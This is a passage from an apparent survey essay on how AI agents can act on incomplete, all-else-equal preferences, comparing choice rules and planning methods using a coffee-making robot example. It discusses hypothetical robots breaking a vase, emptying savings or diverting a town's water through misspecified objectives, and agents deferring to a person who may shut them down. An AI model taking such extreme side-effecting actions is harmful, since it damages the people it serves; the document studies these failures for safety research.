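| Number of outcomes known to be worse | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
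| Longest chain in the graph minus the longest chain above it | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Place in one full ranking that fits the statements | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

All four functions are consistent with every stated preference, but they differ on how to order outcomes that those preferences leave unrelated. Outcome 3 scores higher than outcome 1 on the first two functions, the same on the third and lower on the fourth. Outcome 7 comes last or joint last on three of the functions and joint first on the other. McGeachie and Doyle say that a program may order such unrelated outcomes in whatever way is convenient.

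On the coffee errand, the longest-chain score counts how many of the owner's four goals an outcome meets. Of the 55 pairs of outcomes that her statements leave unranked, the score treats 27 as equally good and ranks the other 28. Grind and Buy both score 3, which implies that quiet is worth exactly four euros to her, though she never said so. An errand that meets every goal except the intact vase scores higher than one that saves the vase and the money but brings no coffee and wakes the neighbours, which is also a preference she never stated.

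The effect is worse for attributes that nobody mentions, because the method ignores them when computing scores. If the owner mentions only coffee, every outcome with coffee scores 1 and every outcome without it scores 0, whatever happens to the vase. The function therefore ranks coffee with a broken vase above no coffee with an intact vase, as the cup count did, even though her statement left the two unranked. Converting an all-else-equal preference into a score can thus produce the same kind of proxy that the preference was supposed to replace.

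### The cost of conversion and the choice of weights

The graph can also become enormous. McGeachie and Doyle give four rules for four attributes:

- ∗∗∗1 ≻ ∗∗∗0
- ∗∗10 ≻ ∗∗01
- ∗100 ≻ ∗011
- 1000 ≻ 0111

Together these rules put all 16 outcomes in a single chain, ordered like the binary numbers from 15 down to 0. With 20 attributes, 20 such rules produce a chain of over a million outcomes, so a program that measures chains step by step takes exponential time in the worst case. In this example, a program could instead read each outcome as a binary number. McGeachie and Doyle left open how hard the problem is for cleverer methods.

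Their follow-up paper, *Efficient Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences* (2002), presents a method that avoids building the whole graph where possible. The program first assumes that all attributes are independent, then groups attributes together when it finds a pair of rules in which the preference about one reverses with the value of another. For the owner's dinners, it would group the wine with the main course and leave dessert by itself. It builds a small graph and a score for each group, multiplies each score by a positive weight and adds them up. Some rules cover several groups and conflict within one of them, so the program uses a constraint solver to decide which group's score should follow which rule, and linear programming to find suitable weights. If no weights work, it can merge groups or return to the full graph. The method takes polynomial time when conflicts are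 manageable and the size of each group grows only logarithmically with the number of attributes.

When the rules don't conflict, a program can choose any positive weights and get a function that agrees with the rules, but the owner did not supply any weights. Her four goals agree with a function that gives coffee a weight of 100 and the vase a weight of 1, and also with one that reverses those weights. A robot would give up the vase for a cup of coffee if it maximized the first function, but not if it maximized the second.

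McGeachie later gave users a way to supply some of this information. In *The Local Geometry of Multiattribute Tradeoff Preferences* (2007), a user can say that color is five times as important as price when repainting a house, and the program requires utility to rise five times as fast with better color as with better price. The user can also compare examples, such as a 3 GHz laptop for $1,500 and a 3.4 GHz one for $2,000. These statements rule out many unwanted utility functions. But the method produces a single function however few statements the user offers, so the program still makes the comparisons the user left out. Its guess may be right if the user has a preference and didn't state it, but if the user has not formed one, the function misrepresents the user whatever number it assigns.

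### Eckersley's argument from impossibility theorems

Some researchers want AI systems to keep such gaps. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have a complete ranking of outcomes, because ethicists have proved that every complete ranking violates some strong moral intuition. One of the theorems, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, concerns four plausible principles about populations. Its structure is easiest to see with four imaginary populations:

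- Small: a million people, all very happy.
- Mixed: the same million, slightly happier, plus a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living.
- Flat: as many people as Mixed, all equally well off, with lives slightly better than those of the people added in Mixed.
- Flat-plus: the same number as Flat, all a little better off, but still with lives barely worth living.

Flat-plus is better than Flat, because everyone is better off and equally so. Flat is at least as good as Mixed if equality matters enough and the added group is large enough. Mixed is no worse than Small, because the original people gain and the new people have lives worth living. Yet Small, with its very happy people, seems at least as good as Flat-plus. In a complete ranking, these four judgments imply that Small is better than itself.

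A partial order can avoid the contradiction by leaving some of these pairs unranked, but Eckersley proves that at least two of the comparisons in any such cycle must be unranked. If only Small and Flat-plus were unranked, the other three judgments would still put Flat-plus above Small by transitivity.

Eckersley also considers a system that assigns probabilities to complete rankings, which might imply a 70% probability that one outcome is better than another. The contradiction then becomes a minimum level of uncertainty, since in a cycle of four judgments at least one must have at least a 25% probability of being wrong. This approach treats a missing ranking as unknown, whereas a partial order can also represent the absence of any ranking. He finds probabilities more flexible, because a partial order doesn't determine what an agent should do when it must choose between unranked outcomes.

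Eckersley argues that learning values from human feedback does not escape the theorems if the result is still a complete ranking, and that people's answers to individual questions will reflect the same conflicting principles. He does not think a fixed exchange rate between principles would help either. A rate between total and average well-being that seems sensible today could become absurd if technology allowed a much larger population, because the total would far outweigh the average. Some philosophers accept one of the unwelcome conclusions. Michael Huemer, for instance, defends the view that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a view into an AI system while people disagree deeply about it.

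This last reply supports caution more than incompleteness. One of Arrhenius's principles may be false. A correct complete ranking could then exist, and the gap would be in our knowledge of it. Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will usually tolerate other agents, while those with certain, open-ended objectives will try to disempower them.

### The argument from incommensurable values

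In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) start with the values of a single person, who must choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. Freedom and security are good in such different ways that it may make no sense to call either option better, but a reward function would still have to set an exchange rate between the two. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this lack of a comparison a preferential gap, and cite experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and by Nielsen and Rigotti (2023) as evidence that real people have such gaps.

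Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modeling human decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each of her values separately, then combines these evaluations as far as she can, and finally decides using a ranking that may be incomplete. The second stage depends on context, so the same person may trade money against sleep when ordering coffee but refuse to trade freedom against money when choosing a country. They therefore think learning a reward function can be suitable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale.

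For other tasks, they recommend formats that can represent gaps, including CP-nets, rewards with several components, and utilities given as intervals. They reject listing a person's comparisons between possible futures, because the list would be impossibly long and would give little guidance in new situations. Much of the appeal of reward functions is that they are compact.

### Replies in defence of completeness

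A single choice doesn't show whether someone preferred an option or picked it arbitrarily. Clara might choose law because the deadline arrived and still refuse to say that it was better. Likewise, emigrating or deciding to stay doesn't by itself show that a person has ranked freedom against security, though economists who infer preferences from choices would say it does. The same problem affects AI training data in which people must choose one of two answers.

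A second defence treats the gaps as unknown preferences and averages over the possibilities. If Clara's two utility functions each have a 50% chance of being right, law and music both average 5.5. Averaging gives a complete ranking, but because the two careers tie exactly, the raise would decide between them, and Clara denies that it would. The ranking also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling every number in the first function doesn't change how that function ranks any lottery, yet law then averages 9.5 and music 6.5. A defender of averaging has to explain why one scale is the right one.

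Defenders also appeal to money pumps, which they say can exploit an agent with incomplete preferences as well as one with cyclic preferences. A more practical argument is that decisions have to be made whether or not the values are commensurable. Britain's National Health Service compares treatments by quality-adjusted life years, which count each year of life saved in proportion to its quality. A hospital without such a measure still has to choose which patients get scarce beds, and the relative weights its choices imply may be harder to inspect and criticise than a published number. Eckersley accepts that systems allocating medical resources must make these trade-offs, openly or otherwise. He objects to a system that always ranks one outcome above another, or treats them as equal, even when the moral principles behind the ranking conflict.

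## How an agent can choose when options are incomparable

A robot whose owner has left several errands unranked still has to do one of them, or nothing. Economists, statisticians and roboticists have proposed various rules for acting on a partial order, and these can lead to very different choices even in a small decision like this one:

| Option | Cups of coffee | Vase | Savings left (€ thousand) |
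|---|---|---|---|
| a0: do nothing | 0 | intact | 10 |
| a1: make one cup at home | 1 | intact | 10 |
| a2: rush and break the vase | 3 | broken | 10 |
| a3: buy a café | 100 | intact | 0 |

The owner has told the robot only that more coffee is better, all else being equal. This makes a1 better than a0, because the two differ only in coffee. In each of the other five pairs, the vase, the savings or both differ, so her statement does not rank the two options. Adding that intact vases and larger savings are better would not help, because each option in these pairs would be better than the other on at least one attribute.

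| Rule | What the robot may choose |
|---|---|
| Undominated rule | a1, a2 or a3 |
| Status quo rule, with a0 as the default | a1 is the only permitted change |
| Picking one completion | a1, a2 or a3, depending on the completion |
| Minimax regret over all completions | no clear choice, since all four options tie |
| Fixed priority order | a1, a2 or a3, depending on the order |
| Asking the owner | whatever she chooses |

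### The undominated rule

The undominated rule permits any undominated option, here a1, a2 or a3. Whichever of the three the robot picks, it ignores none of the owner's stated preferences. The rule needs no further information. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) traces the version for uncertain probabilities to Aumann's 1962 paper and names Peter Walley as its champion.

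The drawback of this rule is that making coffee at home, breaking the vase and spending all the savings are equally acceptable. The rule always leaves the robot at least one option, but often leaves several. The choice then depends on a random draw or the order of the options in the program. The robot could make coffee at home on Monday and break the vase on Tuesday without violating any preference its owner has stated.

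### The status quo rule

*Knightian Decision Theory* (Bewley, 1986) drops the assumption that preferences are complete and adds an assumption of inertia, under which the agent leaves the status quo only for an alternative it prefers. If the robot's default is to do nothing, it may make a cup at home, but it may not rush or buy the café.

In Bewley's theory, options are incomparable because the agent's beliefs are uncertain. As *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) explains, the agent has one utility function but a set of probability distributions, and it prefers an option only if that option has the higher expected utility under all of them. A larger set leaves more pairs unranked, so the agent stays with its current option more often. The published version, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), offers three ways to make this inertia precise and treats defending its rationality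 as the central problem.

The rule lets the owner justify every change the robot makes by a preference she stated, but it also makes the robot pass up changes she would have welcomed. If she was about to throw the vase away, for example, she would happily have accepted three cups and a broken vase. The robot's choice also depends heavily on the default. If it already has a standing order to buy the café, the rule makes it go ahead, because no option is ranked above a3.

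Under this rule, even a tiny side effect can keep the robot from acting. Suppose a home-made cup uses ten cents' worth of beans. Then a1 and a0 differ in money as well as coffee, so her statement no longer ranks them and the robot never makes coffee. The designer could record savings only to the nearest euro, but then a thousand cups would cost €100 while each was recorded as costing nothing.

### Choosing through completions

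An agent that picks one completion always has a ranking to act on. There are 12 ways to rank the four options without ties while keeping a1 above a0. Six of them put a1 first, three put a2 first and three put a3 first. The owner has given no reason to choose one ranking over another, so the designer decides what the robot does by choosing the completion. The cup count is one such completion, and a robot that maximizes it buys the café.

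Isaac Levi instead keeps all the admissible completions and permits every option that is best under at least one of them. In the coffee table example, this gives the same result as the undominated rule. The two rules can differ when completions must take a particular form, such as expected utility. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares them on six bets on a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 28% and 70%. Each probability in that range gives a full ranking of the bets, so it serves as a completion.

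| Bet | Payoff for heads | Payoff for tails | Range of expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 |

At every probability in the range, bet 5 has a higher expected payoff than bet 4, and bet 1 has a higher one than bet 6, so the undominated rule permits only the other four. But bet 5 is never the best, because bet 2 beats it if the chance of heads is 40% or less, and bet 3 beats it if the chance is 40% or more. Levi's rule therefore permits only bets 1, 2 and 3.

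A cautious agent might compare the bets by their lowest expected payoffs, and would then choose bet 5, which Levi's rule excludes. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) describes a theory that uses this worst-case rule to complete a unanimity ranking. If every expert on a panel ranks one option above another, the agent can justify that preference to anyone. Where the experts disagree, the agent compares the options by their most pessimistic evaluations. Troffaes points out that more precise beliefs leave fewer permitted options under the undominated rule and Levi's rule, whereas the worst-case rule usually selects a single option even when the agent knows nothing.

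An agent can also use a compromise criterion, which ranks more pairs of options but not all of them. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024) describes the choice among such criteria as a trade-off between decisiveness and conviction. Its own criterion ranks one option above another if both its best-case and worst-case evaluations are higher. On Troffaes's bets, requiring agreement at every probability ranks only 2 of the 15 pairs, while the compromise ranks 5. One of the extra comparisons puts bet 2 above bet 1, although bet 1 has the higher expected payoff whenever heads is more likely than tails.

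An agent using minimax regret chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's regret under a completion is the gap between its utility and that of the best available option. The rule is meant to protect the agent from a choice that turns out to be badly wrong, but a partial order doesn't limit the size of these gaps. Even if we scale every utility function so that the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 1, a0, a2 and a3 each have a regret of 1 under some completion, and a1's regret can come as close to 1 as we like. The rule therefore can't separate a1 from a0, even though a0 is worse in every completion.

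Counting places in the ranking avoids the problem of scale, but adding worse options can change the robot's choice. At worst, a1 comes third out of four, while every other option can come last, so the robot makes coffee at home. If we add two clumsier rushes, which also break the vase but bring only two cups and one cup, a1 can come fifth out of six. The original rush is better than both new ones, so it can't come lower than fourth. The robot therefore switches to the original rush and breaks the vase.

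The owner can make the rule useful by limiting the completions. Suppose she says her savings are worth thousands of cups, which rules out the café, and the vase is worth between 0 and 12 cups. She could then lose at most two cups' worth of value if the robot makes one cup at home, in the case where the vase is worthless, and up to ten if it rushes. The robot makes coffee at home. If she had said between 0 and 3 cups, she could lose only one from the rush, and the robot would break the vase. The choice therefore depends on the upper end of her estimate, which may be little more than a guess.

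### A fixed priority order

Under a fixed priority order, the robot compares options on the most important attribute first and uses each later attribute only to break ties. This requires the owner to say which direction is better for every attribute, and then to order the attributes. There are six possible orders for coffee, vase and money:

- Both orders that put coffee first lead to a3, as does vase, then coffee, then money.
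- Both orders that put coffee last lead to a1.
- Money, then coffee, then vase leads to a2.

The rule fails to pick an option only if two options tie on every attribute, and anyone can check the robot's reasoning. It suits cases where one consideration should override the rest. Benavoli and colleagues propose it for shutdown, so that an instruction to shut down takes priority over any task the robot is doing.

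The rule is usually too strict for ordinary goods, as are the importance statements in TCP-nets. If the home-made cup again uses ten cents' worth of beans, the robot now does nothing under both orders that led to a1. Letting the order vary with the situation can help. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) gives each context its own priority order and presents an algorithm that computes a policy for each context, then combines them into one policy without cycles. The researchers tested it in simulation and on a mobile robot. Their method assumes that the orders are known or can be inferred from expert data, and they acknowledge that deciding which objective comes first is both an ethical and a technical question.

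### Asking the person

If the owner has an unstated preference, the robot can ask her about it. Two questions are enough for the coffee table: whether she prefers a1 or a2, and then whether she prefers that option or a3. A more general answer, such as "never break anything for the sake of coffee", would also settle later cases.

A robot needs a reason to ask, however. Benavoli and colleagues study a game in which the robot can act immediately, do nothing or defer to a person, who may switch it off. They prove that the robot always remains under supervision if the person is rational. If the person makes mistakes, this holds only if the robot explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she wants. A robot that treats its best guess as certain may have no reason to consult someone who might answer wrongly.

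Asking questions takes time and can affect what is at stake. For example, a robot that asks its owner about coffee at six in the morning has to wake her. She may also be unreachable when the robot has to decide. And if she has no preference between the options, her answer won't help the robot choose. Forcing her to pick one lets the robot act, but the robot shouldn't record her answer as a lasting preference.

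### How many options remain

The number of permitted options grows quickly with the number of attributes. Suppose each option has n attributes, the owner has said which direction is better for each, and the values are random, independent and never exactly equal. Option A then beats option B on any one attribute with probability 1/2 and on all n with probability 1/2ⁿ. B beats A on all n with the same probability, so the chance that the pair is ranked is

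2 × 1/2ⁿ = 2^(1−n).

With 10 attributes, one option is better overall in 1 in 512 pairs. When all ten were yes-or-no attributes, the share was 11%, because options often tie on a yes-or-no attribute and a tie doesn't stop one option from being better overall.

The expected number of undominated options among N, written E(N, n), follows from a short argument:

1. With one attribute there is a single best option, so E(N, 1) = 1.
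2. With n attributes, sort the options from best to worst on the last attribute. Only the options ahead of the k-th one can dominate it, since those behind it are worse on that attribute.
3. The k-th option is therefore undominated exactly when none of the k − 1 options ahead of it beats it on all the other n − 1 attributes. Among k random options, an average of E(k, n−1) pass this test, so each has a probability of E(k, n−1)/k of passing.
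4. Adding these probabilities gives E(N, n) = E(1, n−1)/1 + E(2, n−1)/2 + … + E(N, n−1)/N.

For four options and two attributes, this gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.08. With three attributes, it gives 1 + 1.5/2 + 1.83/3 + 2.08/4, or about 2.88, close to the three undominated options on the coffee table. The numbers for 100 options are as follows.

| Attributes | Chance that a random pair is ranked | Expected undominated options out of 100 |
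|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 43.9 |
| 10 | 1/512 | 93.8 |

With ten attributes, the undominated rule eliminates about six of every 100 options. An owner who compared the remaining 94 two at a time would have to answer 93 questions to find her favourite.

Real attributes are seldom independent. If good options tend to be good in every respect, more pairs are ranked. If the attributes share a fixed budget, as in the model of housework hours, fewer pairs are ranked. The calculation also assumes, optimistically, that the owner has given a direction for every attribute. If she forgets even one and it differs between every two options, no pair is ranked and all 100 options remain.

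### Uncertain outcomes

So far, each option has led to a single known outcome. Most real plans could turn out in several ways, and a ranking of outcomes gives little guidance about which plan to prefer. For example, someone who ranks coffee above tea and tea above water has a complete ranking of the three drinks, but that ranking doesn't settle whether she would rather have tea for certain or an even chance of coffee or water.

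Wellman and Doyle observed that extending goals to uncertain plans involves stochastic dominance. Call a set of outcomes upward-closed if, for every outcome in the set, it also includes all outcomes that are at least as good. Plan P stochastically dominates plan Q if P is at least as likely as Q to end in every upward-closed set, and more likely to end in at least one. The ranking of outcomes can't support any preference beyond this:

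1. Suppose P is less likely than Q to end in some upward-closed set.
2. Give every outcome in that set a utility of 1 and every other outcome a utility of 0. Then adjust the numbers very slightly so that better outcomes within each group also score higher.
3. The resulting utility function agrees with the ranking of outcomes, and Q has the higher expected utility.
4. A person with this ranking might therefore prefer Q, so the ranking alone can't make P better.

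The condition is very demanding when outcomes are only partially ordered. Suppose making coffee at home carries a one-in-a-million chance of knocking over the vase. The outcome of doing nothing and all outcomes ranked above it form an upward-closed set. Doing nothing is certain to produce an outcome in this set, but making coffee is very slightly less likely to, because coffee with a broken vase is not ranked above doing nothing. Making coffee therefore no longer dominates doing nothing, however small the risk. Almost every physical action carries some risk of this kind, so the robot would stay idle under the status quo rule.

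### Planning with partially ordered goals

Roboticists have developed planning methods that accept a partial order as input. Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2022), in *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals*, give two reasons for doing so. A robot may have to act with incomplete information about preferences, for example after losing contact with a server, and some outcomes have no common basis for comparison. Their example is a robot bee that pollinates flowers for a gardener called Bob. It has enough battery for 12 steps, can't pollinate in the rain and must hide when a bird enters its square. Bob distinguishes four outcomes:

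- p1, the best: tulips first, then at least one other kind of flower.
- p2: two kinds of flower, starting with daisies or orchids.
- p3: tulips only.
- p4, the worst: only daisies, only orchids or nothing.

Bob does not rank p2 against p3. The method builds an automaton, a simple machine that tracks which outcome the robot's actions so far amount to, and combines it with a model of the garden, which gives 36,649 states. For each outcome, it treats the probability of doing at least that well as a separate objective. Bob's objectives are the probability of p1, the probability of p1 or p2, and the probability of p1 or p3. Rahmani and colleagues prove that no policy dominates a given policy if every alternative that raises one of these probabilities lowers another.

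Finding all such policies is generally infeasible, so the researchers drew 100 random sets of weights and found the policy with the highest weighted sum for each. None of the resulting policies dominated another. They include these three:

| Policy | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly tulips | 24% | 1% | 74% | 1% |
| Mixed | 17% | 47% | 36% | 0% |
| Never tulips first | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

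No policy reached p1 more than about 24% of the time, because p1 takes all 12 steps and leaves no time to wait for the bird or the rain. Bob's stated preferences permit all three policies, and which one the robot bee follows depends on the weights. The partial order therefore rules out bad policies, but the final choice still depends on completing the order with a weighted sum, which is a scalar objective. The weights also don't represent a stable attitude to the flowers, because their effect depends on how reliably the bee moves. With equal weights and reliable movement, the bee ended with tulips only 70% of the time. When it reached its intended square only 70% of the time, the same weights led it to p2 82% of the time.

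In a later version, Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024), in *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments*, compare three ways of extending a ranking of outcomes to policies. The strong order is ordinary stochastic dominance, which they describe as conservative. The weak order considers only the probability of doing at least as well as each outcome. The weak* order considers the probability of avoiding each outcome and everything below it. They compare the orders on a set of four outcomes ranked like Bob's:

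| Policy | Best outcome | First middle outcome | Second middle outcome | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Bold | 30% | 20% | 0% | 50% |

The weak order ranks the bold policy higher, the weak* order ranks the cautious one higher, and the strong order ranks neither above the other. So a designer who chooses the weak or weak* order to rank more policies also chooses an attitude to risk that Bob never expressed. Building the models for the unreliable bee took about 40 minutes in 2022 and about 5 seconds with the new version in 2024, on a somewhat faster computer.

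Other planners avoid gaps in preferences by counting goals or adding up their values. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) considers robots that can't guarantee all their goals, such as visiting each of five rooms. One kind of strategy maximizes the number or total value of the goals the robot can guarantee in advance. Another adapts to what the robot observes to maximize the number or total value of the goals it actually achieves, and always does at least as well as the first. Both need a value for each goal or the assumption that all goals count equally.

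In *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives*, Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu (2025) add an opponent. Their method gives rank 0 to every undominated outcome, rank 1 to the outcomes that are undominated once those are removed, and so on. It then looks for the lowest rank that the agent can secure with probability one, whatever the opponent does. The running time is quadratic in the size of the game and linear in the number of ranks.

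One test of the method uses a five-by-five grid where one drone delivers packages and another tries to stop it. The delivery drone prefers delivering package 1 to delivering only package 2 or only package 3, and prefers delivering both 2 and 3 to delivering only one of them. It can guarantee an outcome of rank 0 from some starting squares, while from others the opponent can prevent every delivery, so the ranks help an operator decide where to launch the delivery drone.

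Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that ranks don't capture everything in a partial order, since two incomparable outcomes can have different ranks. In the coffee example, a1, a2 and a3 have rank 0 and a0 has rank 1. Suppose the robot can't make coffee safely and the café is not for sale, so only a0 (doing nothing) and a2 (rushing and breaking the vase) remain. A planner using these ranks would choose a2, although the owner never preferred it to a0.

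Kulkarni and colleagues argue that when two players with opposite preferences both follow the method, neither can improve their worst case by changing strategy alone. The proof assumes that an outcome's ranks for the two players always add up to the same number, which isn't true in the coffee table example. For each of a0 and a1, the sum is 1. But a2 and a3 can't be compared with any other outcome, so each has rank 0 for both players and the sum is 0. The proof therefore doesn't cover partial orders like the owner's.

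## Whether all-else-equal preferences prevent extreme outcomes

In the four-option coffee decision, the status quo rule let the robot make a cup at home but not break the vase or buy the café. The rule supplies one premise of an argument that all-else-equal preferences keep an agent safe:

1. The owner's preferences rank one outcome above another only if the two have the same residual.
2. The robot leaves the default outcome only for an outcome that her preferences rank above it.
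3. Therefore the robot never alters anything that she did not mention.

The argument is valid, and it also applies to several statements at once if the residual is whatever none of them mentions. In the housework example, the robot has 12 hours a week, and the owner says that more cooking and more cleaning are each better, all else being equal, but again forgets the boiler. The default is the old timetable of two hours of cooking, two of cleaning and eight of upkeep. This uses all 12 hours, so the robot can't add to cooking or cleaning without taking time from something else, and it changes nothing. True utility stays at 3.47, whereas the proxy in the earlier example drove it down to 1.26 and would have driven it lower. However, the robot also never reaches the best timetable, which is worth 4.16.

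All-else-equal preferences can still be useful when there is slack. If the old timetable had used only six hours for upkeep and left two hours idle, the robot could give one of the idle hours to cooking and the other to cleaning, which would raise true utility from 3.18 to 3.99.

### Holding omitted attributes fixed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a similar result for a scalar proxy that includes some attributes and omits others. They suppose the robot can keep every omitted attribute at its starting value, and they define the proxy as the person's true utility function with those starting values filled in. The proxy then equals true utility in every state the robot can visit, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility.

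This requires the proxy to weigh the included attributes correctly. Suppose upkeep is fixed at eight hours, but the owner's proxy gives cooking ten times the weight of cleaning. The boiler stays in good condition, but the robot spends 3.64 hours cooking and 0.36 cleaning, and true utility falls from 3.47 to 2.36.

All-else-equal preferences need no weights. As long as true utility rises whenever a mentioned attribute improves and the rest stays the same, every change that the status quo rule permits makes the owner better off. However, the robot can't trade one attribute for another. If the old timetable had been three hours of cooking, one of cleaning and eight of upkeep, a robot maximizing a correctly weighted proxy would have moved an hour from cooking to cleaning and raised true utility from 3.18 to 3.47. The all-else-equal robot would have left the timetable alone, because the owner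 never said how much cooking she would give up for a cleaner floor.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that their result doesn't establish how much utility the person gains. They also expect it will be hard to keep a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

### How much depends on the choice rule

Without the status quo rule, the same preferences permit extreme outcomes. Under the undominated rule, the housework robot may choose any timetable that uses all 12 hours, including 12 hours of cooking and no cleaning or upkeep. A better timetable would have to give at least as many hours to every task and more to at least one, which would exceed the budget. Counting only whole hours, 455 timetables fit the budget. The rule permits the 91 that use all 12 hours and excludes the 364 that don't, whether the owner has mentioned one, two or all three tasks.

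If the robot picked one of the 91 at random, it would have a 25 in 91 chance of making the owner better off than under the old timetable and a 36 in 91 chance of dropping at least one task altogether.

A single choice made under this rule can also look exactly like the choice of a scalar maximizer. If the robot can divide hours freely, the set of timetables is convex, which means that any mixture of two options is also an option. In a convex set, every undominated option maximizes some weighted sum of the attributes, with no negative weights and at least one positive one:

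1. Take an undominated option z, and consider all the points, feasible or not, that are higher than z on every attribute. None of them is an option.
2. These points form a convex set, and so do the options. Two convex sets that do not overlap can always be separated by a flat boundary, which for two attributes is a straight line.
3. The boundary must pass through z, because z is an option and there are better points as close to it as we like. Points on the boundary all have the same weighted sum, and no option has a higher one.
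4. No weight is negative. The better points extend without limit in the direction of each attribute, so a negative weight would put some of them on the wrong side.

The timetable with 12 hours of cooking maximizes the weighted sum with weights of 1, 0 and 0, which is just the number of hours spent cooking. In *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell mentions a similar result for groups of people, which he attributes to the economist John Harsanyi. If everyone starts with the same beliefs about the future, a policy that can't be improved for one person without harming another maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities.

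The result can fail when the options don't form a convex set. If three options score (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) on two attributes, neither of the first two dominates (1, 1). But one of them has a higher weighted sum than (1, 1), whatever the weights. Other scalar functions rank (1, 1) first, such as one that scores each option by its lower number.

A robot that follows the undominated rule can act like a maximizer once without being one. A robot that maximizes cooking has to cook for 12 hours, whereas a robot under the undominated rule could just as well give each task four hours. But a robot with no drive towards extreme outcomes may still produce them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares two kinds of ignorance. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network knows nothing about the world or what people want, and will probably fall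 over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary reward function knows how the world works, and will probably rearrange it into something unrecognizable. A capable robot that picks an undominated outcome at random and then brings it about is more like the superintelligent robot than the untrained one.

Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe if it maximizes almost any fixed reward function over outcomes. A safe function would have to contain an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Doing nothing is safe in their model. In one of their examples, a superintelligent coding agent arrives at an electricity company and does nothing, which leaves the company no worse off. Their proof assumes that, once the designer's wishes are given, the reward function carries no further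 information about the world. This assumption doesn't hold for an agent under the status quo rule, because what the agent may do depends on what would happen by default.

So much of the protection against extreme outcomes comes from the status quo rule, but not all of it. If outcomes are ranked by cup count, the same rule lets the robot leave the default for any outcome with more coffee, and the robot may break the vase or buy the café. The rule protects the things the owner forgot to mention only if her preferences don't rank outcomes that differ in those things.

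### Actions always change something else

Making coffee uses water, warms the kitchen and wears down the grinder. According to *low impact*, an article on the website Arbital, every event has some effect on every later event. Even twitching a thumb sends out gravitational ripples that eventually exert tiny forces on atoms across the galaxy. If the residual includes the position of every atom, every action changes it, so a robot under the status quo rule can never act. This is an extreme version of the earlier problem with ten cents' worth of coffee beans.

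Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, come close to implementing the strict reading. Their robot sorts the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change and those nobody has told it about, and it treats the last group as forbidden. In their main example, the robot has to cross an office to turn off a switch. The fastest route dirties a carpet. Two others require opening a door and moving a box that might contain something fragile. A fourth avoids the boxes but still goes through the door. The robot may not take any of these routes until someone tells it about the carpet or the door. Zhang and colleagues accept that there may be no permitted plan, and that if there is one, the user may find it needlessly inefficient.

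Their remedy is for the robot to ask the user, but only about features that its best plan would change under some possible set of answers. In the office, one of the doors and one of the boxes never matter, so the robot doesn't ask about them. If it may interrupt the user only once, to ask about a limited number of features, it chooses the ones that minimize its greatest possible regret. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 1,500 small simulated offices, each with ten carpets placed at random. The robot found the best question every time, and its advantage over a simpler, greedy method was largest when many carpets mattered and it could ask about only a few. In a later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, they consider a robot that starts without a safe plan and tries to find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

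Zhang and colleagues' robot can act at all because its list of features is short. The list includes carpets and doors but not air temperature or the positions of atoms, so warming the air doesn't count as a change.

### Attributes missing from the description

A short list lets the robot act, but it leaves everything else unprotected. Suppose the robot finds a fifth option in the coffee decision:

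| Option | Cups of coffee | Vase | Savings left (€ thousand) | Town's water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a0: do nothing | 0 | intact | 10 | flowing |
| a1: make one cup at home | 1 | intact | 10 | flowing |
| a4: divert the town's water | 100 | intact | 10 | diverted |

If the designer describes outcomes only by coffee, vase and savings, a4 and a1 differ only in coffee, so "More coffee is better, all else being equal" ranks a4 above a1. Both are better than doing nothing, so the status quo rule permits both, and a robot that takes the best permitted option chooses a4 and diverts the water. The undominated rule is even worse, because a4 dominates a1 and the rule therefore forbids the robot to make a single cup at home. A scalar maximizer that counts cups would rate a4 and the café equally, at 100 cups each, so the all-else-equal robot is hardly any safer in this case.

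If the designer adds the town's water to the list, a4 and a1 are unranked and the status quo rule permits only a1. The owner doesn't have to say anything about the water. All-else-equal preferences therefore protect an attribute that the owner never mentions, but only if the designer includes it in the framing. This still improves on a scalar objective, which requires someone to remember the attribute and give it a suitable weight.

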